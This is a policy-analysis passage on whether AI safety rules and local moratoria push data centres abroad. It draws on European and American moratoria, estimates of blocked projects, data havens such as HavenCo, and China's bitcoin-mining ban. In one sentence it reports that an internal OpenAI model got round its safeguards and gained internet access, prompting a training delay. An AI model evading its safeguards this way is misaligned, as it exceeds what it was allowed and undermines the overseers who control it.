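Some of the blocked demand seems to have gone to other European cities. Irish newspapers reported in 2022 that Amazon and Microsoft had shelved projects worth about €2 billion and were considering London, Frankfurt and Madrid instead. Frankfurt and Madrid are in the EU, and the EU allows personal data to flow freely to the UK. The companies were looking for electricity and could find it within the reach of European law.

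In December 2025 the regulator replaced the halt with conditions. A new data centre must now provide power plants or batteries that can match the demand it asks for, and supply that power to the wholesale market. Within six years, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. These conditions make building in Dublin possible again but more expensive, so projects could still go abroad.

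Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer froze new data centres in July 2019 because of pressure on land and the grid. A year later they replaced the freeze with limits on total growth and on location. In February 2022 the national government temporarily banned new data centres that cover more than ten hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts. The ban followed a political fight over Meta's plan to build one at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The government later allowed such sites in only two places, both in the north of the country. Meta dropped the Zeewolde plan in the summer of 2022.

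Nobody has traced where Amsterdam's demand went. Many colocation customers want to be there because it has one of the world's largest internet exchanges, which a building in another country would not give them. Some probably waited or took space in existing buildings. Frankfurt and Paris grew quickly in the following years, but they would have grown without the freeze. Singapore's customers had a place with spare power a few dozen kilometres away, while Amsterdam's had no equivalent outside the Netherlands.

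### American moratoria

Most American restrictions are local. Local governments adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026 (Miklian, 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). Birmingham, Alabama, for example, paused applications for the largest data centres for 180 days in March while it decided what conditions to set.

The 603 restrictions were in 445 counties, about 14% of all counties in the country. A county is counted even if only one of its towns has acted, so a company that meets a moratorium still has most of the country to choose from. But fewer places have enough power, and restrictions spread. Miklian found they were more frequent in counties whose neighbours had already adopted one.

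Miklian matched the restrictions to 2,191 data centre projects and found that early action was associated with less construction. Restrictions adopted within six months of a project's announcement were the most likely to stop it. The difference was largest in counties with no recorded protest, which Miklian reads as evidence that councils can act effectively on their own. But those counties tended to have less local news, so protests there may have gone unrecorded. Counties may also have moved fastest against projects that were already weak, so the comparison does not prove that early restrictions reduced construction.

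According to the study, companies' threats to build elsewhere have lost force because many residents oppose the data centres and would be pleased to see them go. Such threats still give companies power over officials who want the investment. The warning that AI rules will drive data centres away assumes that the public wants to keep them.

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on large new data centres. Governor Hochul stopped new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The pause can last up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026) and immediately halted about $10 billion of development (Bisnow, *N.Y. Governor Signs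 First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause on sites above 20 megawatts in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay.

Texas followed New York within weeks. Governor Greg Abbott had said the previous November that he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid, and on 21 September he halted their environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Both pauses last until state agencies finish an audit of planned sites' power, water, ownership and tax breaks. The grid operator expected to finish its part by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A few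 days before Abbott's second order, the board of Loudoun County, the hub of Northern Virginia's data centre industry, voted to pause new applications.

Anthropic and Fluidstack announced in November 2025 that their first sites would be in Texas and New York. The pauses may not affect those sites if they already have their permits and grid connections. But a developer that had moved its next project from California to Texas to escape SB 53 would still have had the same safety duties, and could then have faced a freeze on grid connections.

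New York will begin enforcing its AI law, the RAISE Act, in January 2027, in the middle of the state's pause on large data centres. Construction there will probably fall in 2027, and a researcher who considered only the date of the AI law could wrongly blame it for the fall.

### After the November elections

Voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them on 3 November 2026. Miklian counted 42 proposals, all decided against data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures and one exception. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut and Defiance banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts, while those in Granville and Urbana banned all data centres.

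*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the next governors of three states have backed pauses. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, and Hannah Pingree, in Maine, have called for statewide halts to data centre construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa urged Governor Greg Abbott during the campaign to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. These were campaign positions, and a governor who takes office after a pause has begun may find it easier to set conditions than to extend it. But Georgia and Texas are among the largest data centre markets, so even short pauses there would affect national construction.

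Developers have started to challenge local bans in court, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. If they win often, the number of restrictions will overstate how much land is closed to them.

### How much has opposition blocked?

Published estimates of blocked projects range from $64 billion to $260 billion. They look contradictory because they cover different periods and count different events.

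| Source of the count | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | Third quarter of 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | Not given | About $130 billion |
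| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | Stopped because of community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, published the first-quarter figure in *Q1 2026* (2026), and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported the second-quarter figure. Both figures count projects that wait a few months for a hearing together with projects that are cancelled. A few very large projects can change a quarter's total, so the fall from $130 billion to $68 billion does not show that opposition eased.

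Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) leaves out delays. Its figures imply about $130 billion of cancellations in the first half of the year, which is reasonably consistent with Data Center Watch's count of $198 billion in blocked or delayed projects. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. However, some projects cancelled after protests may have failed for lack of power or money.

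The climate company Relae counted 16 cancelled projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae's count is half of Heatmap's for the same three months, perhaps because Relae requires clearer evidence that opposition caused a cancellation, or because it found fewer projects.

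Some published figures are wrong or out of date. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which cannot be right if one quarter accounted for $64 billion. Johnson probably meant $271 billion. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives $64 billion as the value of projects blocked or delayed as of August 2026, but the law firm seems to have repeated an older Data Center Watch estimate for May 2024 to March 2025. Relae's $64 billion for one quarter is a separate figure that happens to be the same.

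The counts shouldn't be added together, because a project that one tracker recorded as delayed in March could be among another's cancellations in August. They also all rely on announced sums, which are unreliable. Heatmap's $260 billion would have paid for roughly 5.5 to 7.5 gigawatts at $35 billion to $47 billion a gigawatt. The true capacity could be higher, since some announcements leave out the cost of the chips.

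The largest gap for siting is that these counts don't show where a company proposes to build next. A developer that withdraws a plan in one county may file it again in the next, and the project would then have only moved 30 miles. Miklian suggests tracking companies' later proposals, which would show where refused data centres end up. Until someone does, the American record is good evidence that rules on buildings stop particular projects, but weak evidence about how much construction leaves a state or the country.

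### Google's two stopped sites

Google had to stop work at a data centre in Belgium and another in Virginia in the same week of November 2026 (Lutz, 2026, *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week*).

The Belgian site is at Farciennes, near Charleroi, and is part of the €5 billion investment Google had announced a year earlier. Google won a permit in 2024 for three air-cooled data centres, then applied to merge two of them into a larger building that would take cooling water from the River Sambre. Wallonia's planning minister overturned the amended permit in August 2026 because of the water demand and the risk of drought. Google appealed and kept building. Greenpeace Belgium filed a complaint with satellite images of the work, and on 26 November inspectors ordered about 300 workers to stop. Google says the original permit is still valid, and a court will hear the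 case in the new year.

In Virginia, a judge stopped construction at Google's campus in Botetourt County on 23 November. County supervisors had added Google's agreement to the agenda during a June 2025 meeting and approved it 5–0 without discussion. The judge ruled that this broke the state's open-government law, voided the county's later actions, and ordered a new public hearing.

Neither case involved an AI model. The Belgian order came four months after the EU had postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, so Google faced a stricter limit on building while Europe's AI rules were loosening. Virginia's lighter approach to AI did not protect the Botetourt site. Google has not announced that it will move either project, and the money it has already spent at both sites gives it a reason to stay.

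### A bill that makes safety law a condition of building

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would directly link AI safety to data centre construction. It would ban new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office. She and Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 25 March 2026, and she introduced the House version on 24 June.

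The ban in the proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is "safe and effective", that workers share in its economic gains, and that data centres do not raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to slow AI development itself so that democratic debate can catch up.

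The ban itself would place no duties on AI developers, but lifting it would require a law on AI models, so the bill is partly a rule on buildings and partly a rule on models. Under the bill, the absence of an AI safety law would stop data centres, the reverse of the usual warning that such laws drive them away. A company that wanted to build would therefore have a reason to lobby for an AI safety law.

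That reason might be weak in practice, because a safety law would satisfy only one of the conditions. Companies would also struggle to predict when the ban would end, since "safe and effective" could mean anything from published safety frameworks to proof that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. That uncertainty would encourage them to wait or to build abroad.

A national ban would stop developers from moving to another state. To limit building abroad too, the bill would prohibit exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections for safety, workers and the environment. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so a country with no AI law could lose access to them. The EU could argue that its AI Act meets the safety test. If the EU also met the labour and environmental tests, data centres might move to one of the most heavily regulated places in the world.

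The bill is unlikely to pass while President Trump, who has ordered agencies to speed up data centre permits, can veto it. Some senior Democrats support it. Jim McGovern, the party's leading member on the House Rules Committee, is a cosponsor and in November called for "an immediate change to the status quo", according to McLaren. If a similar bill became law, the building ban would be what halted construction, though people would surely cite the halt as evidence that safety duties on developers drive data centres away.

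### How often opponents mention AI safety

The bill's sponsors speak of AI's "existential harm", but most people who oppose a local data centre give other reasons. In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup they opposed AI data centres in their area. Gallup asked a separate panel in April to explain their views in their own words, and *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the answers. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned utility bills and other costs, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise.

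Gallup attributes most of the remaining opposition to concerns about AI. That category is broader than AI safety, since it would include people who fear losing their jobs to AI. Its size is also hard to work out from the other figures, because people could give more than one reason.

Studies of public arguments found a similar order. A Heatmap review of contested projects, described in CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, found concerns about water in more than 40% of cases, followed by energy use, electricity prices and noise. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres by position, then grouped the opponents' arguments by topic. Resource use made up 42.8%, secrecy and disputes over siting 34.2%, political opposition 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8%.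 AI safety did not form a separate group.

That result is weaker than it looks because the model's instructions listed worries about water, electricity, cost and health as opposition, but not worries about AI. The model could therefore have classed posts about dangerous AI as neutral or political.

People who speak at planning hearings also have a reason not to mention AI. A county can refuse a permit because of noise or water but has no power over how a company tests its models, so an opponent who mainly fears AI is more likely to succeed by talking about water. Anonymous surveys avoid this problem, so their results are more useful than hearing records.

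Two surveys taken a few months apart provide the best evidence on whether fear of AI is driving the backlash against data centres. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in spring 2026 to 61% that summer. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly, and neither did the 68% who thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. Fear of AI may explain part of the opposition that already existed, but it does not explain the rise. A new AI safety law would therefore probably do little to make a county more willing to host a data centre.

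## The record of data havens

Unlike a moratorium, a data haven tries to attract data centres, using light or protective law. Some havens had little else to offer, so if light law can attract computing by itself, it should have done so there.

The idea of a data haven dates from the 1970s, when privacy laws covered only the databases inside a country's borders. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how companies responded by shipping computers and storage media to countries with looser laws. An association of German detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Many governments later closed this gap by restricting transfers of personal data abroad. Looser laws attracted data in these cases only because the stricter laws stopped at the border.

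### From Anguilla to a sea fort

HavenCo, the most famous data haven, grew out of Sean Hastings's disappointment with Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. Hastings, an American, had started a hosting company there, but he came to think the island was corrupt and "hardly the libertarian mecca" he had expected. Gambling and pornography were illegal, and a court could order a company to close.

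Hastings and another programmer, Ryan Lackey, considered using a Pacific island or building their own off San Diego. They settled on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. No country recognises it, and in 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters beyond the platform.

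HavenCo opened in 2000 and appeared on the cover of *Wired*. It offered to host almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. The founders promised armed guards, fast links to several countries, and nitrogen-filled server rooms that intruders could enter only with breathing equipment. They projected revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year and hoped to float the company for $500 million. But they told investors that, in the worst case, HavenCo would accept British law and operate as an ordinary British colocation data centre.

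### Ten customers and a satellite link

Lackey left the company and told a hacker conference in 2003 what had really happened. The nitrogen did not exist, and the tower that was supposed to hold the servers had never been full. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Space for a server cost roughly ten times as much as on land.

The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company that provided service over it then went bankrupt, which cut HavenCo off for two months. Its backup was a satellite link that carried 128 kilobits a second, so sending a gigabyte would take more than 17 hours.

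HavenCo also fell out with its host. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from legally bought DVDs, with only one viewer per disc at a time. Sealand had signed no copyright treaties, but the Bates family refused because they feared that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure them. Lackey later complained that HavenCo had "more restrictions placed on us than a U.S. ISP".

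That November the family agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey said they broke the agreement within days, shut him out, seized personal computers he had left behind and never repaid the $220,000 he was owed. Roy's son Michael Bates disputes this account and says he also put a great deal into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

By 2006 HavenCo was hosting from London, according to Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II* (2012). Its 2007 terms banned copyright infringement and any pornography that was illegal in the EU, and its website went offline in 2008. A plan to revive the company in 2013 put the servers in the EU and the United States and left only encryption keys and other rarely used data on Sealand.

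### Why light law was not enough

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. Its customers gained almost no protection, since they and their managers still lived and worked in ordinary countries. A German court could order a Berlin company to hand over emails it kept on Sealand, and punish managers who refused. IBM sued one HavenCo customer that sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM computers, and the two settled years later.

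Gambling sites, which should have been ideal customers, had little use for HavenCo. To take payments in a country, they usually had to set up a company there, and they then tended to rent servers there too. Criminals had even less use for HavenCo, because they could rent a server anywhere with a stolen credit card. People with controversial opinions could often publish legally on cheaper servers. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

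HavenCo depended on companies in other countries for all its internet connections, and it had so few that governments could easily block them. But a bankruptcy damaged those connections more than any government did.

HavenCo also had little protection against the Bates family. Sealand's constitution gave its monarch the final say in making, enforcing and interpreting the law, so Lackey had no independent court to turn to. He could have sued in another country, but he expected a court there to reject Sealand's claim to independence, on which the whole business rested. Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2012) concludes that a data haven is not viable in the smallest possible state.

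HavenCo is a poor test of whether light regulation alone attracts hosting, because it was also expensive, disorganised and badly connected, and it opened as the dot-com boom was ending. Grimmelmann gives a better example of law affecting where websites are hosted. Websites with hate speech that is illegal in much of Europe operate from American servers, and gambling sites that are illegal in the United States operate from European ones. Both places offer cheap, reliable hosting, so legal differences can determine where a site is hosted. However, these sites need very little computing, and their legal advantage is large because the whole business may be illegal on the other side of the Atlantic.

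### Iceland's media law and its electricity

Unlike Sealand, Iceland had real courts and a parliament, founded in 930. In June 2010 that parliament voted unanimously for the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative, a plan to give journalists, their sources and whistleblowers some of the strongest legal protection in the world. Big Think's *Risk in Icelandic Media Haven* relayed a warning from an *Economist* blog that it is hard for one democracy to stand too far outside international norms. In 2016 Inverse was more enthusiastic, crediting the initiative with Reykjavik's rise as a data haven.

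The dates do not support that claim for the larger data centres. Verne Global announced its site at Keflavik in 2008, two years before the vote. The initiative was also a resolution asking the government to prepare laws, and a general whistleblower law did not pass until 2020.

Cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power is a better explanation, along with a cold climate that makes cooling easier. Verne reused buildings on a former American military base. In *Data centers as infrastructural in-betweens* (2019), the anthropologist Alix Johnson describes the whole industry on that peninsula as growing up in the ruins of the base. BMW moved some of its car simulations to Keflavik in 2012, and it had no obvious need for laws that protect journalists. Cryptocurrency miners also came for the power. In December 2021 the national power company, Landsvirkjun, turned new miners away because it was short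 of electricity.

Only a few undersea cables connect Iceland to other countries, so it best suits work that can tolerate some delay. A company choosing Iceland for such work would care about taxes and the price of power, not media law.

The law did attract some customers. Small Icelandic web hosts advertise the country's protection of free speech to people who publish controversial material. But the protection has limits. In 2013 Icelandic police copied a server of the online drug market Silk Road at the request of American investigators. Iceland also applies the GDPR, so a company trying to escape European privacy law would have no reason to go there.

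### Small financial centres

Papadakis and Savona found the most data centres per head in small financial centres, many of them tax havens. Part of this pattern comes from dividing by very small populations, so it is weaker evidence that lenient laws attract computing than it seems. The United States has 7 data centres and cloud providers per million people, Britain has 5 and Germany has 4. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, would have 25 per million if it had only one.

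The data don't include the size or opening date of each data centre, so a few racks in Bermuda count as much as a large campus in Virginia, and it is impossible to check whether a country's data centres came before or after a tax cut.

These data havens do not all have light data laws. Of the 13 whose exports were studied, six apply the GDPR, including Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus. Another, Singapore, stopped approving data centres for more than two years. Finance is a more plausible common factor, since it makes up the largest share of the group's digital exports.

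Low taxes may have attracted the banks, which then needed data centres nearby. The direct effect of tax on computing is probably smaller, because a company can move profits to a low-tax country by transferring a patent to a subsidiary there, without moving any servers. Electricity is unlikely to explain the group, which includes both Iceland, with plenty of cheap power, and Singapore, with little to spare. The data cannot show how much each factor contributed, but they give no reason to think that loose rules on technology were the main one.

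### Data embassies in the Gulf

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under that other country's law, as CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* explains. Estonia, which had suffered serious cyberattacks in 2007, agreed to set one up in Luxembourg in 2017, and Monaco followed in 2021. Both aimed to keep government records safe if something happened at home.

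Some Gulf states see data embassies as a way to attract business. Bahrain passed a law on hosting them in 2018 and is the only country to have done so, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 as part of an effort to attract foreign governments and companies, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). One of the three types of hub in the draft would be for the sole use of a foreign government. The law was still a draft in August 2026. Despite its name, it would not regulate AI, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* points out.

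In a data embassy, a customer's data would stay under the law of the customer's own country, however strict, whereas HavenCo offered light regulation. The host offers to keep its own courts and officials away from the data, which removes one objection to storing it there.

There is little sign that this offer has decided where large data centres go. Amazon announced in September 2017 that it would open data centres in Bahrain, the year before the law, although the government may have promised the law during negotiations. The Gulf's largest AI projects are in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, neither of which has a data embassy law in force.

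Cheap power, money and access to chips explain those projects better. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* puts industrial electricity in the two countries at five to six cents per kilowatt-hour. At Epoch AI's American average of 8.34 cents, a one-gigawatt site would pay about $200 million to $290 million more a year. According to Latitude Media, the Gulf deals could not have been as large if Washington had kept its planned limits on chip exports. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes American cloud, chip and AI companies as central to both countries' plans, so the projects still depend heavily on American policy.

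Local opposition and grid shortages are also pushing American companies to look abroad, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Saudi Arabia is offering AI companies computing capacity, capital and access to its market, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

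The best argument that law influences where data centres get built is that investors want to know which rules will apply before they commit billions of dollars. An opinion article, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, argues that Saudi Arabia's legal framework gives them this certainty. Neither Gulf country has a binding AI safety law either, but neither had one before the boom, when they attracted far less computing. Demand for AI and access to American chips have changed since then, so the two countries are weak evidence that light regulation attracts data centres.

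Legal guarantees also cannot protect data centres from attack. In March 2026 drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) reports strikes on technology and energy sites in the Emirates and Bahrain. The firm still expected American investment there to hold up over the long term.

The war may increase demand for data embassies as backups. The research firm Gartner expects at least 15% of countries in volatile regions to have formal agreements by 2029, compared with only a few countries now (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*). But government records take up little space, so even a sharp rise in agreements could add very few megawatts.

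### What carries over to AI training

Network problems like HavenCo's would be easier to solve for an AI training site, because the finished model can leave in one transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An ordinary data centre link of 10 gigabits a second could send it in under half an hour, while HavenCo's satellite link would have taken about four years.

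Electricity is a much bigger obstacle for an AI data haven than it was for HavenCo, which could run its servers on generators. A one-gigawatt site would use more than 40% of the electricity that Iceland generates. Most small states could not supply that much without building an entire power system for one customer. HavenCo could also use ordinary servers, while an AI haven would need chips, and American export rules limit who can buy the best ones.

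The lesson about hosts matters more for AI than it did for HavenCo because more money is at risk. Lackey lost some computers and the $220,000 he was owed, whereas the one-gigawatt site in the earlier cost example contains $26.7 billion of computers. A developer would want courts that can rule against the government, or at least a host that would lose a lot of other investment if it broke its word. A government that promises almost no regulation may be unable to offer either.

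HavenCo's customers needed little computing, and some had businesses that were illegal at home, so moving a server seemed to offer a large legal benefit at a small cost. For most AI developers, moving would cost a lot and bring little legal benefit, because they need enormous amounts of computing and their safety duties largely follow them abroad. People who want to adapt an existing model for a crime are more like HavenCo's customers, since they may need only a few chips. But they could rent those under a false name in an ordinary country, as criminals did with servers.

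The German detective agencies are a closer parallel for a developer that faces a rule on machines inside one country. They could escape the rule by moving their data, as a developer could by moving its training. The developer would still need somewhere with enough chips and power, and its existing contracts might stop it from moving quickly. AGSI reports that the leading American developers have committed most of their training to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon through 2027, so the Gulf can compete only for marginal training runs. Running AI for businesses is a larger market, but there the Gulf would have to compete on price and latency with Virginia, Dublin and Singapore.

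## Whether a licence or a pause on training would move computing abroad

None of today's AI safety laws lets a government forbid a training run. If one did, but covered only computers inside the country, developers would have the same reason to leave as the German detective agencies had. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians and AI companies discussed powers close to this.

### Blocking a release and blocking a training run

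Most of the American proposals concern finished models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an advanced model it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

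Anthropic drafted its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. To stop a model under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

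A government's power to block the release of a model gives a company little reason to train abroad. If the US government kept a model off the American market, the ban would apply whether the developer had trained it in Ohio or Norway.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger measure that would let the government block "internal frontier training" and internal use as well as commercial releases (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

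The effect of a licence or pause on where data centres get built would depend on whether it covered a company's training everywhere or only training within the country. Anthropic's framework from June would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and are large by measures such as AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If a training licence used the same test, an American company that met it would need a licence even for a run in Norway. If the licence covered only runs on American soil, the company could train in Norway without one.

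A licence based on where the machines are would be riskier for a single state than for a whole country. Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. If California required a licence for training runs in the state, a developer could rent computers in Arizona and keep its staff, customers and chip suppliers. The Senate draft would rule out such a state licence by overriding state AI laws.

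### What the authors and critics fear

Amodei and his critics have said more about rivals than about data centres moving abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. To counter that danger, he proposes combining American rules with limits on chip exports to China, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors, but the reasoning holds for any developer that has to slow down. These measures do not address American companies that train abroad. To do that, the law would have to cover a company wherever its computers were.

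David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs but companies making small custom models could not. This is a claim about which companies would survive in the market, and it could hold even if no data centres moved.

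Two recent delays give a rough idea of how far a developer would go to avoid a compulsory one. Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained internet access. Both companies chose their delays and could end them, so the delays gave neither a reason to move the work abroad.

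A compulsory wait would cost a company more if its computers sat idle. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier cost example costs about $24 million a day, so 90 idle days would cost about $2.2 billion. If the site did other work worth 90% as much, the loss would fall to about $220 million. A new data centre abroad would take far longer to build than the wait would last. To avoid the wait, the company would have to rent existing computers abroad, and in a boom it might not find enough. But a developer that was refused permission to train a model at home might be willing to wait years for a site abroad.

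### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The closest test of a ban on computing is China's decision in June 2021 to stop bitcoin mining. Miners use specialised computers to compete to add entries to bitcoin's shared record, which earns them new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated each country's share of the world's mining power using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computers and split the earnings.

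| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | – | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the figures up to April 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the later ones. China's share of bitcoin mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points in the 19 months before the ban, so the ban sped up a decline that had other causes.

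Most of the jump in the American share between April and August 2021 can be explained by Chinese machines shutting down, without any moving to the United States. If every Chinese machine had shut down and nothing else had changed, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to about 31%. It reached 35.4%. Kazakhstan's share would have risen from 8.2% to about 15%, and it reached 18.1%.

The network's total computing power is better evidence of movement, because anyone can estimate it from bitcoin's public record without knowing where the machines are. It fell to 57 exahashes (quintillion guesses) a second on 27 June and had recovered to 194 by 21 December, close to its level before the ban. New machines account for some of that recovery, but a large part of the industry evidently moved to new sites within six months.

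Much of China's mining may never have left the country. Based on the Cambridge figures, the network gained about 67 exahashes a second between August and January. China added about 40 and the United States 28, while the rest of the world declined slightly. The researchers doubt that Chinese miners could have secretly rebuilt so much capacity so quickly. They think many had kept running and used foreign internet addresses to disguise their location, then stopped hiding it. If so, the August figure of zero for China is too low, and the other countries' shares for that month are too high.

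The miners who did leave China wanted electricity and space for their machines. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of American mining at the end of 2021, and the researchers suggest this was because of cheap electricity, available hosting space and favourable laws. Kazakhstan attracted many miners at first, then lost some after power cuts, an internet shutdown and higher taxes. Mining shrank in Russia despite its plentiful energy and border with China, and the researchers suggest that miners were wary because the central bank wanted to outlaw the industry.

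Miners were also used to moving. Before the ban, many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each rainy season for the cheap hydropower. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% in a single season.

The ban is good evidence that prohibiting machines can quickly push computing across borders. It is also evidence that some owners will hide their machines instead.

### How AI training differs from mining

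Hardware for training large models is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining machines. A mining machine can run on its own, so its owner can unplug it, ship it and restart it anywhere with a socket and a slow internet connection. If the power fails, it loses only the time it is off. The chips that train a large model have to sit close together, and the newest come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne, which few buildings can house.

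Bitcoin miners and AI developers also have different buyers. A bitcoin mined in Kazakhstan sells for the same price as one mined in Texas, and nobody has to approve the sale. An AI developer sells mostly to businesses and individuals in countries whose governments could block the product.

Training is easier to move than mining in one respect, because a developer can rent chips abroad instead of moving its own. The work can then move within days if enough suitable chips are available there.

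The number of chips a training run needs depends on its size. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's duties begin, would take about 13,000 chips 90 days. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 26 megawatts, not much more than a typical new data centre in 2023. A run ten times as large would need 130,000 chips and about 260 megawatts, and far fewer places could host it. A licence with a low threshold would therefore be easier to avoid by moving abroad than one that covered only the largest runs.

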